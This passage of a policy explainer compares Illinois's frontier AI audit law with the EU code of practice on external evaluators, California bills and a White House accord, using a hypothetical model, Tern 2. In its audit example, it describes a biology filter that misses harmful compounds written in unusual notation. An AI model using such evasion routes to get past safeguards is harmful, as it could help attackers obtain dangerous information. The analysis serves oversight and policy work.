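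A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal rule instead. The state would first have to find that the federal rule requires equivalent incident reporting and audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and test them against attack, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. That requirement comes from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

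Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Such a company could argue that thorough in-house testing is enough.

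The safety chapter covers more models than the Illinois law. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold.

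The chapter, published as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company to assess at least four risks before it puts a model on the market: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The company must then have independent outside evaluators test the model for each risk, in addition to its own tests.

The evaluators must have expertise in the risk they assess and experience testing models. They must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. The company has to give them adequate time, information and access, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It also can't store or analyse their test questions without permission, a protection that evaluators of closed models have usually lacked. The code leaves much of what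 counts as "adequate" to judgement, so Charnock and colleagues have proposed three access levels to define it more precisely.

The duty has two exceptions:

- **A similar model has already passed.** The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. This suits minor updates, but it should rarely excuse a new flagship model.
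- **The company can't find qualified evaluators.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable is available, it may continue without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company could exploit the second exception by offering a low fee or restrictive terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had accepted. To detect this, the Commission would need to see the offer as well as the result of the search.

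The code also leaves the release decision to the company. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. Evaluators might find a serious danger that the company then judges acceptable. The public may learn little about the disagreement, because companies only have to publish summaries of their model reports, and only when needed to reduce risks.

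EU penalties can be much larger than those in Illinois. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### What each rule would accept from Tern's developer

Suppose Tern's developer has revenue of $2 billion and has trained a new version, Tern 2, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer sells the product in Illinois and Europe, has signed the EU code, and plans to launch Tern 2 in 2028.

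| What the company has | Illinois audit | EU rule on outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| In-house tests only | The company can still pass if its framework promises no outside tests | Not enough, unless an exception applies |
| A vendor's two-week red-team report on the biology filter | Evidence the auditor may read, but no substitute for the audit | Covers part of one risk; the vendor's independence and access are open to question |
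| An accounting firm's report on whether the company followed its framework | Accepted, if the firm has suitable specialists and no financial interest | Not accepted, because nobody outside tested the model |
| Four weeks of tests on all four risks by independent specialists | Useful evidence, but no substitute for the audit | Probably accepted |
| Proof of an early, unsuccessful search for evaluators | Doesn't excuse the audit | Accepted, but the company must weigh the added uncertainty |
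| A later update with no higher scores and no new dangers | The yearly audit continues | No new outside tests needed |

The EU rule covers capability evaluations as well as attacks on safeguards, so a vendor that only looked for jailbreaks could leave most of the duty unmet.

The chapter treats a company's own security separately. Signatories should protect unreleased models with measures such as red teaming and bug bounties where appropriate, but they need regular outside security reviews only if their in-house expertise is inadequate. Tern's developer could therefore forgo those reviews if it judged its own staff good enough.

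### Could a red-team report replace the audit?

A typical report from a vendor such as Gray Swan or Irregular would not satisfy the Illinois law, because it describes only which attacks worked or what a model could do. It doesn't assess whether the company published the right documents, whether a senior employee had the authority to enforce the framework, or whether the company's public statements were accurate.

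A vendor could try to expand its service into a full audit. But if it had tested Tern's filter in the spring, it would be judging its own work in the autumn. The Act's ban on financial interests may not prevent this, because the Act doesn't define the term and expressly allows payment for auditing. However, the Act also requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and independence rules for auditors usually treat reviewing one's own work as a threat, so a cautious company would hire a different firm.

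The EU definition is harder for vendors to apply, because it rules out financial dependence without stating how much income creates it. A vendor that got 2% of its revenue from Tern's developer would have a good case for being independent, while one that got 60% would not. Gray Swan earns most of its revenue from AI developers, but how much comes from any single one isn't public.

### Would the audit reveal a weak safeguard?

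Suppose the framework for Tern 2 requires staff to test the biology filter with 500 harmful requests before each release, and the filter must block at least 95% of them. The filter blocks 490, or 98%. The auditor checks the records, confirms that the test took place before the launch, and reports that the company complied.

All 500 requests were in plain English, but the filter almost always misses a compound when an attacker writes its name in an unusual notation. The safeguard is weak even though the auditor's conclusion is correct.

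Something similar could happen with a real model. GPT-6 Astra's biological safeguards looked weaker on SecureBio's questions than on OpenAI's, and an auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had run its own test would have missed the difference.

A compliance audit could still expose the problem in some cases. The framework must explain how the company reviews the adequacy of its protections before a release. If staff had reported the notation trick in March and the reviewers approved the launch in April without discussing it, the auditor could call that a deviation from the framework. If the company told the public that its filter stopped all known attacks, the auditor could compare that claim with the staff's report.

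Audits should be better at finding broken procedures, such as late reviews of alerts about internal agents. An audit might also have caught the fault behind the break-ins during Irregular's tests, if a developer's framework had required someone to verify that each test was offline.

The law gives companies a reason to promise less. If a competitor's framework says only that it will test its filter "using appropriate methods", the filter could block 60% of the same 500 requests and also get a clean report. Tern's developer would have violated its own framework with any result below 95%, so its more specific promise brought only legal risk. Illinois limits this incentive by requiring every framework to address ten subjects and making companies publicly justify material changes, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for filters.

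### Two California bills and the White House accord

Other proposals would change who does the checking or what a company gains from it. In California in 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 and Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

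| | SB 813, as introduced | AB 1405, as introduced | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Lets the state approve private bodies that certify AI developers | Makes AI auditors enrol with a state agency | Commits companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
| Must developers get an outside review? | No, certification is voluntary | No, it regulates auditors | They have promised to, but no law requires it |
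| Main incentive | Some protection in lawsuits over harm | Auditors need to enrol to do the work it covers | Reputation and relations with the government |
| Main weakness | Certifiers may compete by being lenient | Enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor is competent | Nobody can enforce it in court |

SB 813 would give companies the strongest reason to volunteer, since a lawsuit after a disaster could cost far more than an Illinois penalty. But a lenient certifier would provide the same protection as a strict one, so companies would have reason to prefer the lenient one. The state would need to withdraw approval from bad certifiers, but it might not identify them until someone got hurt.

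AB 1405 would complement the Illinois approach. Its public register, with a way to report misconduct, would help companies and officials find out who does these audits and whether anyone has complained about the auditors.

The accord covers the largest American developers at once, which no state has done. Trump called it "morally binding". It probably wouldn't count as a substitute for the Illinois audit, because the Illinois law accepts only federal rules or guidance that require an audit.

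### Standards and levels of assurance

The Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but those mostly cover how auditors should gather evidence, stay independent and document their conclusions. They don't specify how many jailbreaks a good filter should withstand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems, and that researchers have no stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models.

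Auditors also distinguish between levels of assurance. In a "limited assurance" engagement, an accountant does limited checking and reports that nothing suggested a material error. "Reasonable assurance" requires much more evidence and supports a positive statement that the claims are fair. The Illinois law doesn't specify which level is required, so two companies could publish audits that looked alike but involved very different amounts of work.

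Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier AI. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's private information and rely less on its claims. The highest, AAL-4, would involve continuous checks designed to work even if the company was trying to deceive the auditors. Auditors don't yet have the tools for this level. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

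The scale would make it easier to judge how far to rely on an audit. A report on Tern 2 might state that the company had followed its framework, and that the audit was done at AAL-1 with six weeks of access in the spring. A customer would then know that the conclusion didn't cover a model trained in the summer, and that the auditor had assumed the company's records were honest.

An assurance level, however, measures confidence in a conclusion, not how demanding the standard was. If a company's framework promised almost nothing, an AAL-4 audit would establish with great certainty only whether the company had met that low standard. Auditors also need agreed requirements for the safeguards, such as the range of attacks a biology filter must be tested against. The EU code comes closer to setting such requirements because it calls for tests that use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match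 the skill of realistic attackers.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under both sets of rules, the developer chooses its outside reviewer, just as companies choose their financial auditors. This lets the developer find a firm that understands its systems, agree on security precautions, and start quickly. But the reviewer, like OpenAI's paid assessors, would have an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again.

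Good evidence that this matters comes from a very different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the experiment that Brundage and colleagues cite. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

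Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's controls, and a second team can recheck a chimney in an afternoon. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of assigning auditors from the effect of rechecking their work. Still, Illinois could try a similar system with few administrative changes. The Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, and the state could collect audit fees the same way and assign each company an auditor from an approved list.

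Developers would object that they might get an unsuitable firm or one that also worked for a competitor. Letting each developer reject one or two firms for stated reasons would address most of these objections.

### Are there enough auditors?

State representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, thinks so. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, he pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. Legislators nevertheless postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The EU code's drafters were less confident and made an exception for companies that can't find an outside reviewer.

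A rough calculation suggests that the number of specialists isn't the main obstacle. If eight developers each needed six safety specialists for three months, the Illinois audits would take 12 person-years annually. If the same eight companies each launched four major models a year, and testing each model for each of the four EU risks took three people four weeks, the European tests would take about 30 more person-years. The total of about 42 is roughly a seventh of the annual capacity of a workforce of 300.

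Ties to the developers would rule out some of those people, however. Model launches also tend to cluster, so evaluators may have too much work in one month and too little in the next. Accounting firms can supply staff who know how to check records, but they would have to hire AI specialists from the same small pool.

### The risk of false confidence

A formal audit may be worse than none if people mistake it for proof that a model is safe. Tern's developer could pay for an audit and truthfully put "independently audited" on its website. A hospital choosing an AI assistant might then assume that someone had tried to break the filter.

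But without an audit, the hospital would have only the company's word that it followed its framework at all. An auditor who can read internal records and must sign the result makes outright neglect harder to hide. An audit seems worth having even if the frameworks stay vague for a few years, provided nobody treats it as a replacement for testing the model.

Illinois requires each report to describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader should be able to tell that nobody attacked the filter. The state could make this clearer by requiring the published summary to list which safeguards outsiders had tested in the past year, who tested them, and which safeguards no outsider had tested.
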